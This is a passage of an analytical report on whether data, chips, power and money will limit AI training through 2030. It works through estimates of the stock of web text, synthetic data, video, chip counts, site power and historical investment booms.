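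Licensing might add little to the amount of training data. For example, the same team estimated in 2022 that 10 to 30 million digital books exist, at about 100,000 words each. That comes to between 1 and 4 trillion tokens, or roughly 1% of the effective stock. A publisher's catalogue may still be valuable for its quality, but it will postpone a shortage by a few days at most.

### Counting the web

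Google does not publish the size of its index, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated it from word frequencies. If a word appears on one in 10,000 pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 25 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. They repeated this for 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

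The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and each byte is about a quarter of a token. Multiplying the three gives

2.5 × 10¹¹ pages × 7,000 bytes × 0.25 tokens per byte ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁴ tokens

or 440 trillion. The published median is 510 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues did not multiply single numbers. They gave the inputs log-normal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and combined them by simulation.

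Simulation alone would not raise the answer, since the median of a product of independent log-normal quantities is the product of their medians. The increase probably comes from the lopsided estimate of the number of pages. Its interval extends to 2.5 times below the median but almost five times above it, and a symmetrical bell curve fitted to that interval would be centred on about 350 billion pages, or 610 trillion tokens. The published figure lies between that total and the product of the medians.

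The gap is small compared with the other uncertainties. The interval for the page count alone gives a range of 175 trillion to 2.1 quadrillion tokens. Google's interface for programmers, which the team used, reports about twice as many results as its public website for the same words. The share of the web in English is also uncertain: it is 45% in Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, but one observatory of online languages puts it at 20%, which would make the estimated size of the web 2.25 times as large.

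Developers also can't download Google's index. Common Crawl holds about 75 billion unique URLs, or about 130 trillion tokens at the same page length. That is a quarter of the published total, and developers have to crawl the web themselves to get the rest.

### Quality and repetition

Most web text is of little use for training. It includes duplicates, advertisements, menus and pages written only to attract search engines. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that a developer could keep 10 to 40% of the indexed web, or 51 to 204 trillion of its 510 trillion tokens, without making the model noticeably worse.

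The next adjustment goes the other way, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models on repeated text and found that up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that, each pass was worth less. Their fitted formula is

D′ = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

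U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of new text that would have been equally useful. Four passes means R = 3, which gives D′ = 3.7U. Ten passes give D′ = 7.8U, and D′ never exceeds about 16U, however many passes are made. Villalobos and colleagues used a gain of 3 to 5 times, which is close to the range where repeated text is almost as useful as new text.

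The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale give an effective stock of 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9, or about 400 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues put the stock "on the order of 300 trillion", with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion, but they use about 400 trillion to estimate when demand will catch up with it. They also calculate that the stock is enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This matches 400 trillion tokens, because at 20 tokens per parameter C = 6ND becomes C = 0.3D², which gives 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The 300 trillion figure is best read as a round number, since the stock isn't known to within a factor of three.

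The filter and the repetition almost cancel out, so the effective stock is close in size to the raw one, even though it consists of about 100 trillion distinct tokens that a model reads three to five times.

### A cross-check from internet users

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the stock from the number of people who write online. They assumed the average user produces the same amount of text each year, so total output depends on world population and the share of people with internet access. They modelled that share as a logistic curve that was near zero in 1950 and reached 50% in 2016.

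Fitting an S-curve to the share of people online is much safer than fitting one to AI capability, because the ceiling is known (no more than 100% of people can be online) and the midpoint has passed.

To estimate the total stock, they added up the number of internet users in each year through 2024. Under their curve, this sum is about twelve times the number of users in 2024, so the stock is about twelve years of output at the 2024 rate. They estimated that year's output at 180 to 500 trillion tokens, which makes the total roughly 2 to 6 quadrillion.

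A separate platform-by-platform estimate gives a similar result. Facebook's 3 billion users write about 10 trillion tokens a year, or 100 trillion over a decade. Facebook accounts for 3.6% of web traffic, and if its share of the text is the same, all social media platforms hold about 3 quadrillion tokens. The same calculation gives 1.4 quadrillion from Twitter, 580 trillion from Instagram and 140 trillion from Reddit. The geometric mean of the four estimates is 760 trillion. Adding about 1 quadrillion for messaging apps and about 1 quadrillion for the indexed web, using the upper estimate, gives a total of around 3 quadrillion.

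In estimating the messaging total, the team converted an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, but at 0.8 words per token it should be about 7. Correcting this would raise the total by more than half but hardly change anything that follows.

The agreement gives some support to the estimated size of the resource but less to that of the reserve, because neither check measures how much of this text is any good. The team also tested its growth model on Reddit, where a logistic curve multiplied by an exponential fit monthly submissions better than either curve alone.

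### When demand reaches the stock

The largest training sets of early 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and demand was growing 2.4x a year. With an effective stock of 300 trillion, the crossing formula gives

t = ln(300/10) / ln(2.4) = 3.4 / 0.875 ≈ 3.9 years

which is late 2027. If the web grows 5% a year in the meantime, the date moves to early 2028, the published median. The next table repeats the calculation for other stocks, without growth in the web.

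| Effective stock (tokens) | Demand catches up in |
|---|---|
| 30 trillion | early 2025 |
| 100 trillion | mid-2026 |
| 300 trillion | late 2027 |
| 1 quadrillion | early 2029 |
| 3 quadrillion | mid-2030 |

Using every private message and closed platform in the world at full value would make the stock about ten times as large, but developers would gain only 2.6 years. Villalobos and colleagues give a wider 80% interval, 2026 to 2032, partly because demand might not keep growing at 2.4x a year.

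One reason is that developers choose how much text to use, and many exceed the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to make a model cheaper to run. The team modelled a company that splits a fixed amount of compute between training a model and running it, and that sells more when the model is better or cheaper. The most profitable choice ranged from about the standard ratio to 100 times that, depending on how strongly customers respond to price and quality. Using five times the standard ratio would exhaust the stock of text by 2027, and using 100 times would have exhausted it by 2025. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 11 times the standard ratio.

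Better algorithms slow the growth in demand for text. They reduce the compute needed for a given result by about 0.4 OOMs a year, and some unknown share of this comes from learning more from each token. If half of it did, the need for text would grow by 0.18 OOMs (about 1.5x) a year instead of 0.38, and demand would not reach 300 trillion tokens until 2032. Villalobos and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their central forecast because nobody has measured that share.

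### The 2022 forecast

The same team had previously published a much earlier date. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060. Their median estimate for high-quality text was mid-2024.

At the time, developers preferred text that people had already judged useful in some way. Scientific papers had passed peer review, other editors had checked Wikipedia articles, and some web pages were chosen by the number of upvotes on links to them. The team found that about half of the text in three training sets came from filtered web pages and other user-generated material, and most of the rest came from books, papers and code. They then estimated how many books, papers and lines of code existed, assumed that these made up 30 to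 50% of an ideal dataset, and calculated a total of 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens.

Two findings from 2023 undermined that figure. Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web pages alone can train better models than curated collections, which increased the estimated stock about fivefold. The work on repetition increased it by another 2 to 5 times. Together these changes account for most of the rise from 11 to 300 trillion tokens. With data use growing 2.4x a year, a stock 27 times as large lasts another 3.8 years, which roughly matches the median's move from 2024 to 2028.

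The estimate of the resource barely changed. In 2022 the team's combined estimate for all usable text, good and bad, was 740 trillion words, or about 930 trillion tokens, less than twice the later figure for the indexed web. Like Alberta's oil reserve, the reserve of text grew because people learned to process lower-grade material. The 2022 paper listed better filtering of low-quality sources as one reason its forecast might be wrong, but did not include that possibility in the calculation.

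Its forecast of demand held up well. In April 2024, Llama 3's training set of 15 trillion tokens exceeded the estimated limit of 11 trillion, within months of the median date forecast for reaching it. No shortage followed, because the estimated limit was too low.

This is a reason to be careful with the 2024 estimate too. It is based on the assumptions that filters keep 10 to 40% of the web and that repeating data multiplies the effective supply by 3 to 5. Both ranges describe what developers could do in 2023. Rewriting poor pages instead of discarding them would raise the share kept. The revisions so far have mostly been upward, but there have been only two estimates.

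### Dataset sizes since 2024

Epoch AI keeps a record of training datasets, which runs to August 2025 in the version used here for the following sizes.

| Model | Developer | Released | Dataset (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
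| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 trillion |

Training datasets grew 2.4-fold in the year between Llama 3 and Qwen3, exactly the forecast rate. From Chinchilla to Qwen3, they grew about 2.9x a year. Epoch AI gives a higher rate of 3.7x a year for language datasets in general, but its series starts in 2010, when many research datasets had only a few million words.

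Starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, demand would reach 300 trillion in September 2027 if it grows 2.4x a year, or in December 2026 if it grows 3.7x a year. This difference may explain why two of Epoch AI's statements from 2025 do not quite match. *AI in 2030* says that developers could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027, while *What will AI look like in 2030?* says there is enough to keep scaling until at least 2027.

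The record lists 150 trillion training tokens for gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025. That would be half the effective stock, but the figure looks like an inference from compute. OpenAI said only that it had used trillions of tokens. Dividing Epoch AI's compute estimate for the model, 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by six times the 5.1 billion parameters it uses for each token gives 160 trillion, though some of that compute may have gone into post-training. The listed figure is also more than six times the one for the smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day.

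The disclosed sizes come mainly from companies that publish their models, while the makers of the most capable systems rarely disclose how much text they use. The totals also include more than human-written web text. Meta counted images and video in Llama 4's 30 trillion tokens, and Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write some of Qwen3's training text and to extract more from scanned documents. Demand for human-written web text has therefore grown more slowly than the table suggests. Developers started using substitutes well before they reached the estimated limit, perhaps because the quality of web text declines as they use more of it.

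In early 2025, models showed no sign yet of being limited by a lack of text. Epoch AI looked at GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the first models known to have used more training compute than GPT-4, and found that their benchmark scores had improved about as much as expected from the extra compute.

### Websites that block crawlers

The supply of training data can shrink as well as grow, just as a mineral reserve can shrink when a landowner closes a mine. Website owners blocked AI companies from 25% of high-quality data sources between 2023 and 2024, according to a Data Provenance Initiative study cited in Benzinga's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Rings Alarm Bells*.

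The crossing formula suggests that this matters little for the date. Losing a quarter of the stock brings the date forward by ln(1/0.75)/ln(2.4) years, or about four months, and losing half brings it forward by less than ten months. Developers may also keep copies of pages they collected before the owners objected.

But the calculation treats all text as interchangeable. A newspaper is more likely to block crawlers than an abandoned blog, so the lost quarter probably contains more than a quarter of the value. It also contains most of the reporting on recent events, which old copies can't replace. The blocks could matter a great deal to a company that wants its model to cover last month's events, while hardly affecting an estimate in trillions of tokens.

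### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

AI systems can also write training text themselves, and in sufficient quantity. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2024 that its models were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, which is more than the whole Qwen3 dataset. But a model can only write what it has already learned or can work out.

Models can generate useful training data for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a problem in only 5% of its attempts. The developer has it try 100 times, runs a checker over the results and keeps the five or so correct solutions. Training on these makes the model more likely to succeed the next time. The new information comes from the checker, which separates good reasoning from bad more reliably than the model could alone. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards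 works on the same principle, but it adjusts the model after each batch of attempts instead of first building a dataset.

This method has enlarged the supply of useful training material in those subjects. In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. The reasoning models released since then are trained largely in this way. Epoch AI thinks they strengthen the evidence that synthetic data is useful, and that a data bottleneck, while hard to rule out, "seems surmountable". Its report *AI in 2030* adds that post-training might soon use as much compute as the initial training on text, and that this shift could continue even if a shortage of text stopped developers from scaling up the initial training.

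Checkable problems then become the scarce resource. A web page's tokens are used in training once or a few times, while a model can attempt one good problem thousands of times. But somebody has to supply problems that are neither trivial nor impossible for the current model, and nobody has published a count of such problems comparable to the count of web pages. The oil comparison does not help much, because models can write new problems as well as solve them, and the supply of suitable problems changes whenever the model improves.

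No program can check whether most other writing, such as an essay on the causes of the First World War, is sound. If a model grades its own essays, its blind spots affect both the writing and the grading. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) treats the lack of a checker as the main obstacle to synthetic data outside formal subjects, and also warns that generated text is too uniform to train a robust general model. Recent progress has been weaker on work that computers cannot grade, which fits this account.

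Training on unchecked synthetic text may even make models worse. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose rare material, an effect called model collapse. If a fact appears in one document out of 10,000, and a model that imitates the collection perfectly writes 10,000 new documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. A second model trained only on those documents could not learn it, and each further generation would lose more.

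Model collapse is a weaker objection to using synthetic text than it first appears. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that collapse does not happen if developers add synthetic text to the original human text instead of replacing it, and developers have no good reason to discard the human text. The most relevant experiment for estimating the size of the stock would compare a model trained on, say, 100 trillion human tokens and 200 trillion unchecked synthetic tokens with one trained on 300 trillion human tokens. Such a test is too expensive to run at that scale just for the answer. The evidence from smaller models supports using synthetic text as a supplement, but it doesn't give a rate at which synthetic tokens can substitute for human ones.

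### Images and video

Comparing pictures with text requires an estimate of how many text tokens an image is worth, and published estimates differ enormously. One study found that an image contains at least as much information as three text tokens, while software that prepares images for AI models often turns each one into hundreds of tokens. Villalobos and colleagues used 30, roughly the geometric mean of these figures. People take about two trillion photographs a year, so at 30 tokens each, ten years of photographs are worth several hundred trillion tokens, similar to the text on the indexed web.

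The team counted each second of video as one image. Users upload more than 500 hours to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. The team puts ten years of this at 100 trillion tokens and, because YouTube has about 7% of internet traffic, all online video at around a quadrillion. At 30 tokens a second, these inputs give nearly 300 trillion for YouTube and 4 quadrillion for all video, though it is generous to assume that uploads were this high for the whole decade. Thirty tokens a second may also be too high. If the useful part of a video is mostly speech, a second is worth no more than four or five tokens, and the total falls by a factor of six or more.

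Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that images, video and audio could triple the data available for training. If training sets grow 2.4x a year, that postpones by 15 months the point at which they exhaust the supply. The estimate for 2030, excluding synthetic data, is 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. Because compute-optimal training needs compute in proportion to the square of the data, this 50-fold range in tokens means the largest possible training run could be anywhere from 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a range of more than three orders of magnitude. The supply of chips and electricity could well limit training runs more tightly than data does.

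There is little evidence that training on images improves a model's language abilities. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which training on an even mix of text and another kind of data helped with both, but they consider the general question unsettled. A million hours of cooking videos could teach a model a lot about cooking without making it any better at contract law. If so, adding video tokens to text tokens overstates the supply of training data for the skills that most customers pay for, though not for robotics.

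Scientific instruments in astronomy and genomics have together produced the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁸ tokens, about 2,000 times the text on the indexed web. Much of this data is noise or repetition, and it is unknown how well it would combine with text, so the team left it out.

Video has one advantage over text because anyone willing to pay can record much more of it. Factories produced about 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would capture about 1,000 times as much video as the whole web holds. Most of those sensors are in phones, which are often in pockets, so much of the footage would show almost nothing.

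## Estimating how much compute will be available

Data limits a training run only if the developer has enough chips and electricity to process it. Forecasters therefore have to estimate how many AI chips are installed, how many new ones are made each year, and what share of the installed chips one developer can use for a single training run.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 12 to 16 million Nvidia H100s. Cumulative sales had tripled that year to about 20 million H100 equivalents, so output in 2025 was about 13 million. The largest known training run had probably needed the equivalent of 70,000 to 150,000 H100s for 100 days, or around 1% of the stock. A forecaster who estimates the stock correctly can therefore still misjudge the largest run by a factor of ten or more.

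### Counting the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chips in H100-equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second by the H100's, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵. (At 16-bit precision, the H100 performs about half as many.) Google's TPUv7 performs 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures are based on the chips' specifications, and real performance also depends on memory and networking.

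Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the revenue of Nvidia, the largest seller, by an estimated price per chip. It attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the generation of chips that includes the H100. At about $30,000 each, that makes 4.2 million chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave round figures of 4 million chips and $100 billion, or $25,000 each. At his price, $126 billion would mean 5 million chips, so the difference in price alone changes the count by about a fifth. For the next generation, Blackwell, *Methodology* estimates about 2.5 million chips up to October 2025, while Huang's statement implies 3 million.

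Other chips are harder to count. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google chips from their production cost and the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. It relies mainly on a company disclosure for Amazon's chips and on analysts' estimates for Huawei's. Most of its 90% intervals span about a factor of two.

A company's computing power can also be estimated from the power capacity of its data centres. OpenAI disclosed a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts these figures into chip counts by dividing the power added each year by the power needed per installed chip, weighted by the mix of chips Nvidia sold that year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a result of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19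 million. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled each year, but its computing power quadrupled because newer chips do more work per watt.

The 20 million figure counts chips sold, not chips installed. If installation takes three months, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by September, about 16 million. If it takes six months, 12 million were running. The count also includes chips that owners have since retired, but this matters little while sales grow so fast. At the end of 2025, two thirds of the computing power in the count was less than a year old.

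Published growth rates differ because some are for total capacity and others are for the capacity manufacturers add each quarter. Total capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's count. Quarterly additions grew about 6x a year in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 update. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, manufacturers will sell about 33 million H100-equivalents this year, and the total sold will pass 50 million.

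AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million at the start of 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. That implies 22.5 million at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's 20 million. The agreement is partly luck, because Epoch AI's figures imply a smaller stock at the start of 2025, about 7 million, and faster growth.

### From a gigawatt to FLOP

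Power capacity is often the only thing a company announces about a new site. The formula for converting it is

training compute = (site power / power per chip) × operations per second × utilisation × length of run

Utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is often about 40%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but servers, networking and cooling raise the total to about 1,700 watts per chip. For a one-gigawatt site full of H100s:

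1. 10⁹ watts / 1,700 watts ≈ 590,000 chips
2. 590,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second
3. 4.7 × 10²⁰ × 8.64 million seconds (100 days) ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The formula gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s for 72 days at 16-bit precision. This matches the published figure.

The estimate for a one-gigawatt site depends heavily on the other inputs. At 16-bit precision, it falls to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With 8-bit precision, a 300-day run and chips four times as efficient, as Epoch AI expects by 2030, it rises to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 24 times the 16-bit figure. A site's power capacity alone therefore gives only a very rough estimate of its training compute.

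### The 2030 study, limit by limit

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, August 2024) projects how large a training run the world could supply by the end of the decade. The largest runs at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute had grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year since 2010, a rate that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also gives. After six more years of growth at 4x a year, the largest run would be about 4,100 times larger, or 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A training run of that size would exceed GPT-4's compute by the same factor that GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's.

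Few technologies have grown as fast as AI training compute. In their fastest periods, mobile phone adoption grew 2x a year, solar capacity 1.5x and human genome sequencing 3.3x. Epoch AI therefore examined what might stop the trend. The table gives its 80% intervals for the largest training run possible in 2030.

| Limit | Growth rate assumed | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | about 10% a year (regional data-centre power) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
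| Power across several sites | 10–30% a year (US data-centre power) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 30–100% a year (number of AI chips) | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | about 7% a year (text on the indexed web) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | none (delays measured on existing chips) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

To estimate the power available for one training run in 2030, Epoch AI started from about 40 GW of data-centre capacity in the United States, of which AI used 3 GW. Total capacity had grown about 20% a year between 2019 and 2023, and utilities and analysts mostly expected future growth of 10 to 17% a year. At 15% a year, capacity would reach about 90 GW by 2030. Other uses, growing 8% a year, would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the company with the most AI capacity would have a third of it and could devote 80% of that share to one run.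 The run would then have about 8 GW, or 26% of AI capacity, spread over several sites that exchange results after each batch of training text.

The 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, so it is sensitive to the assumed growth rate. If total capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, about 11 GW would be left for AI. At 20%, 59 GW would be left.

In 2024, the main limits on AI chip production were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Capacity to make the processors themselves was less scarce. Two million H100s, roughly that year's expected output, needed only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most advanced chips. TSMC had been expanding packaging by 30 to 100% a year, and Epoch AI applied the same range to AI chips. In its median forecast, one developer would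 have 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Communication delay limits how fast a training run can go, however many chips the developer buys. Each layer of a model needs the output of the layer before it, and each batch of text must be processed and the parameters updated before the next batch starts. Larger batches help, but beyond a certain size they add little.

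The time each layer takes to process a batch limits the size of a training run. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 700 trillion parameters needs 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, or about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens, the size GPT-4 reportedly used. Nine months is about 24 million seconds, which leaves a tenth of a second per batch. Each layer takes at least 120 microseconds per batch, so the model can have at most about 850 layers. Training it would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Slower links between servers lower this limit, and batches that grow with the model raise it. Even the low end of the range for this limit is 15 times the headline estimate.

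The headline estimate of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 matches the trend. Epoch AI concluded that supply would probably be enough for the trend to continue, with power the tightest limit and chips the next. But its range for the compute that power across several sites would allow extends down to a tenth of the headline estimate, so a much smaller maximum was also plausible. The study also left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that a training run of the headline size would require.

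### Megaprojects, railways and the telecoms boom

To judge how much an economy might spend on AI, people usually turn to earlier building booms. The historical shares below are approximate.

| Case | Peak year | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States | 1944 | 0.4% |
| Apollo programme, United States | 1966 | 0.4% |
| Telecoms networks, United States | 2000 | just over 1% |
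| Railways, Britain | 1847 | 7% |
| Military spending, United States | 1944 | 40% |

Epoch AI expects worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is just under 1% of world output. It equals about 3% of US output, but this comparison exaggerates the burden because the spending is not all American.

Judging by the Manhattan and Apollo projects, AI investment would be limited to about $130 billion a year in today's US economy, but it is already more than seven times that. The projects were a poor guide to the whole industry because governments paid for them to reach a single goal and earned no revenue from them. They are a closer match for a single developer such as OpenAI, which expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or 0.15% of US output. Cotra's limit of 1% applied to a single training run, so the industry's total spending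 does not refute it.

Railways are a better comparison for the industry, since private investors built them in the hope of profit. Seven per cent of US output would be about $2.3 trillion a year, so AI investment could slightly more than double before reaching that share. However, British railway investment fell by more than half within three years of its peak. The tracks carried trains for generations, whereas an AI chip probably lasts three to six years. If developers stopped buying chips, they would lose most of their computing power within a few years.

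Wartime economies show how much production a government can redirect. American factories increased their wartime output of fighter planes 2.8x a year, and new AI capacity has recently grown almost as fast in peacetime. But the chip industry can convert only some of its plants to making AI chips, whereas wartime governments could order car factories to build bombers. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production, according to Epoch AI. Manufacturers could therefore make many more AI processors by making fewer phone processors, but they would have to build new lines to package them.

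Electricity grids have grown fast enough in the past that supplying power for AI looks easy. US electricity generation roughly doubled every ten years between 1950 and 1970, and the same growth rate today would add about 35 GW of average output a year. Between 2000 and 2010 the country added a net 250 GW of gas power stations, and China has installed more than 1,000 GW of capacity in a decade. In Epoch AI's central forecast, American AI data centres needed only 27 GW more over six years.

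The comparison fails at the connection to the grid. Utilities in the 1950s served demand that was spread across whole regions and grew predictably, whereas an AI developer wants a gigawatt in one place, preferably within two years. A gas or solar plant can be built in that time, but a new transmission line takes about ten years. The average wait to connect a new power source to the grid had reached five years, and a transformer can take two years to arrive.

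The telecoms boom of the 1990s shows the risk of overestimating demand. Executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly 13x a year, and companies laid cables to match. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year. Investment roughly halved between 2000 and 2003, and most of the new fibre carried no traffic, even though internet use kept growing.

Unlike the unused fibre of the 2001 glut, AI computing capacity so far has customers. The rental price of AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, whereas a glut would have pushed prices down. A glut of chips would be worse than the fibre glut in one way, because unused chips soon become obsolete, while unused fibre could be left in the ground until somebody needed it.

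### Spending and sites in 2025 and 2026

Funding has limited compute less than the evidence from 2024 suggested it would. That year, Epoch AI cited a reported plan for a $100 billion data centre in 2028 as a sign of how much companies might spend. Two years later, the industry is spending about that much every five or six weeks. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

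Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Until recently they could pay for their hardware out of their profits. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, their combined investment was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, further growth in investment would depend on savings, lenders and investors, as it did for the telecoms companies. Epoch AI lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown before 2030.

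Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. xAI's Colossus 1 set the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. By mid-2026, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana had about 700,000, with 1.1 GW of power and a capital cost of $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. The 2024 study had given 1 GW as the low end of its range for 2030. The next record may take longer, since Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, expects no site to be meaningfully larger than xAI's Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027.

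### Power and chip shortages

The total power available to AI has so far grown faster than the study's central forecast, which implied about 8 GW in the United States by mid-2026. By July 2026, AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide. If the United States accounted for half of this, as Epoch AI has assumed in its projections, it had at least 10 GW.

Getting power to a particular building has been harder. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company's main problem was a shortage of buildings with power, and that it might have chips it could not plug in. PJM, the grid operator whose area includes Northern Virginia, pays power stations to guarantee that they will be available. That price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day to about $270 in its 2024 auction, and to $329 in 2025, the highest its rules allowed. Developers have obtained more power than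 expected, but with delays and at a higher price, some of which other electricity customers pay.

New computing power has grown slightly faster than the middle of Epoch AI's forecast range. Epoch AI assumed that chip production would rise 30 to 100% a year and the speed of each chip 44% a year, which together give growth of 1.9x to 2.9x a year. The measured rate since 2024 is 2.5x. The median forecast for 2030 also looks within reach. If one developer has 100 million H100-equivalents for training and this is 26% of the total, the world has about 385 million. The total would have to grow about 1.8x a year for five years to reach that from 20 million at the end of 2025, and it tripled in 2025.

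Packaging was the main constraint on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, but memory then became a larger problem. Epoch AI calculated that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. Memory makers could convert ordinary production lines to high-bandwidth memory, which left less ordinary memory for other buyers. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three main producers, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand.

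The 2024 study had named both packaging and memory as constraints, so the shortages confirm its choice of bottlenecks.

### How much goes into one run

The study's estimate of the share of compute that goes into one training run differed most from current practice. The study assumed that the largest developer might use up to 26% of all AI capacity. OpenAI, probably the largest user of AI compute at the end of 2025, had only 11 to 15% of the AI chips then running, and it used about half of its compute that year to serve customers. In 2024, most of its remaining compute went to research and experiments. If that was still true in 2025, the final training of one model took less than 4% of the world's AI compute.

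A 26% share is still possible in 2030, since the study estimated what a determined developer could do. But it projected that serving customers would take about 20% of compute. Demand from customers has grown very quickly, and chips used to serve them are unavailable for training.

Even so, the largest known training run is ahead of the projected trend. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while compute growing 4x a year from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2024 would have reached 2 × 10²⁶ by mid-2025. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, training compute would now have to grow about 3x a year.

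It is unclear whether developers have kept up that pace since Grok 4. Companies with closed models rarely disclose their training compute, and Epoch AI describes its data on them after early 2025 as limited. Its mid-2026 figures still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. If the trend held, the largest run of late 2026 would use about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An eighth of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could complete that run in 100 days, so a lack of chips would not explain a smaller one. A developer might prefer to use the compute for post-training, experiments or serving customers.

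The total stock of compute could become the tighter limit in the next few years. Until now, the leading developers have increased their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and increase theirs 4x a year while the total stock grows 3x. By the crossing rule, they would use all of it after ln(1/0.2)/ln(4/3), or about 5.6 years, and sooner if other developers grow as fast.

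From then on, they could grow only as fast as the stock. To keep the stock growing 4x a year, the industry would have to more than double its investment annually, even as computing got cheaper. Starting from 3% of US output, spending that doubles every year would pass the peak share of Britain's railways in about 15 months. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy dramatically.

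## How past estimates of resources and technologies turned out

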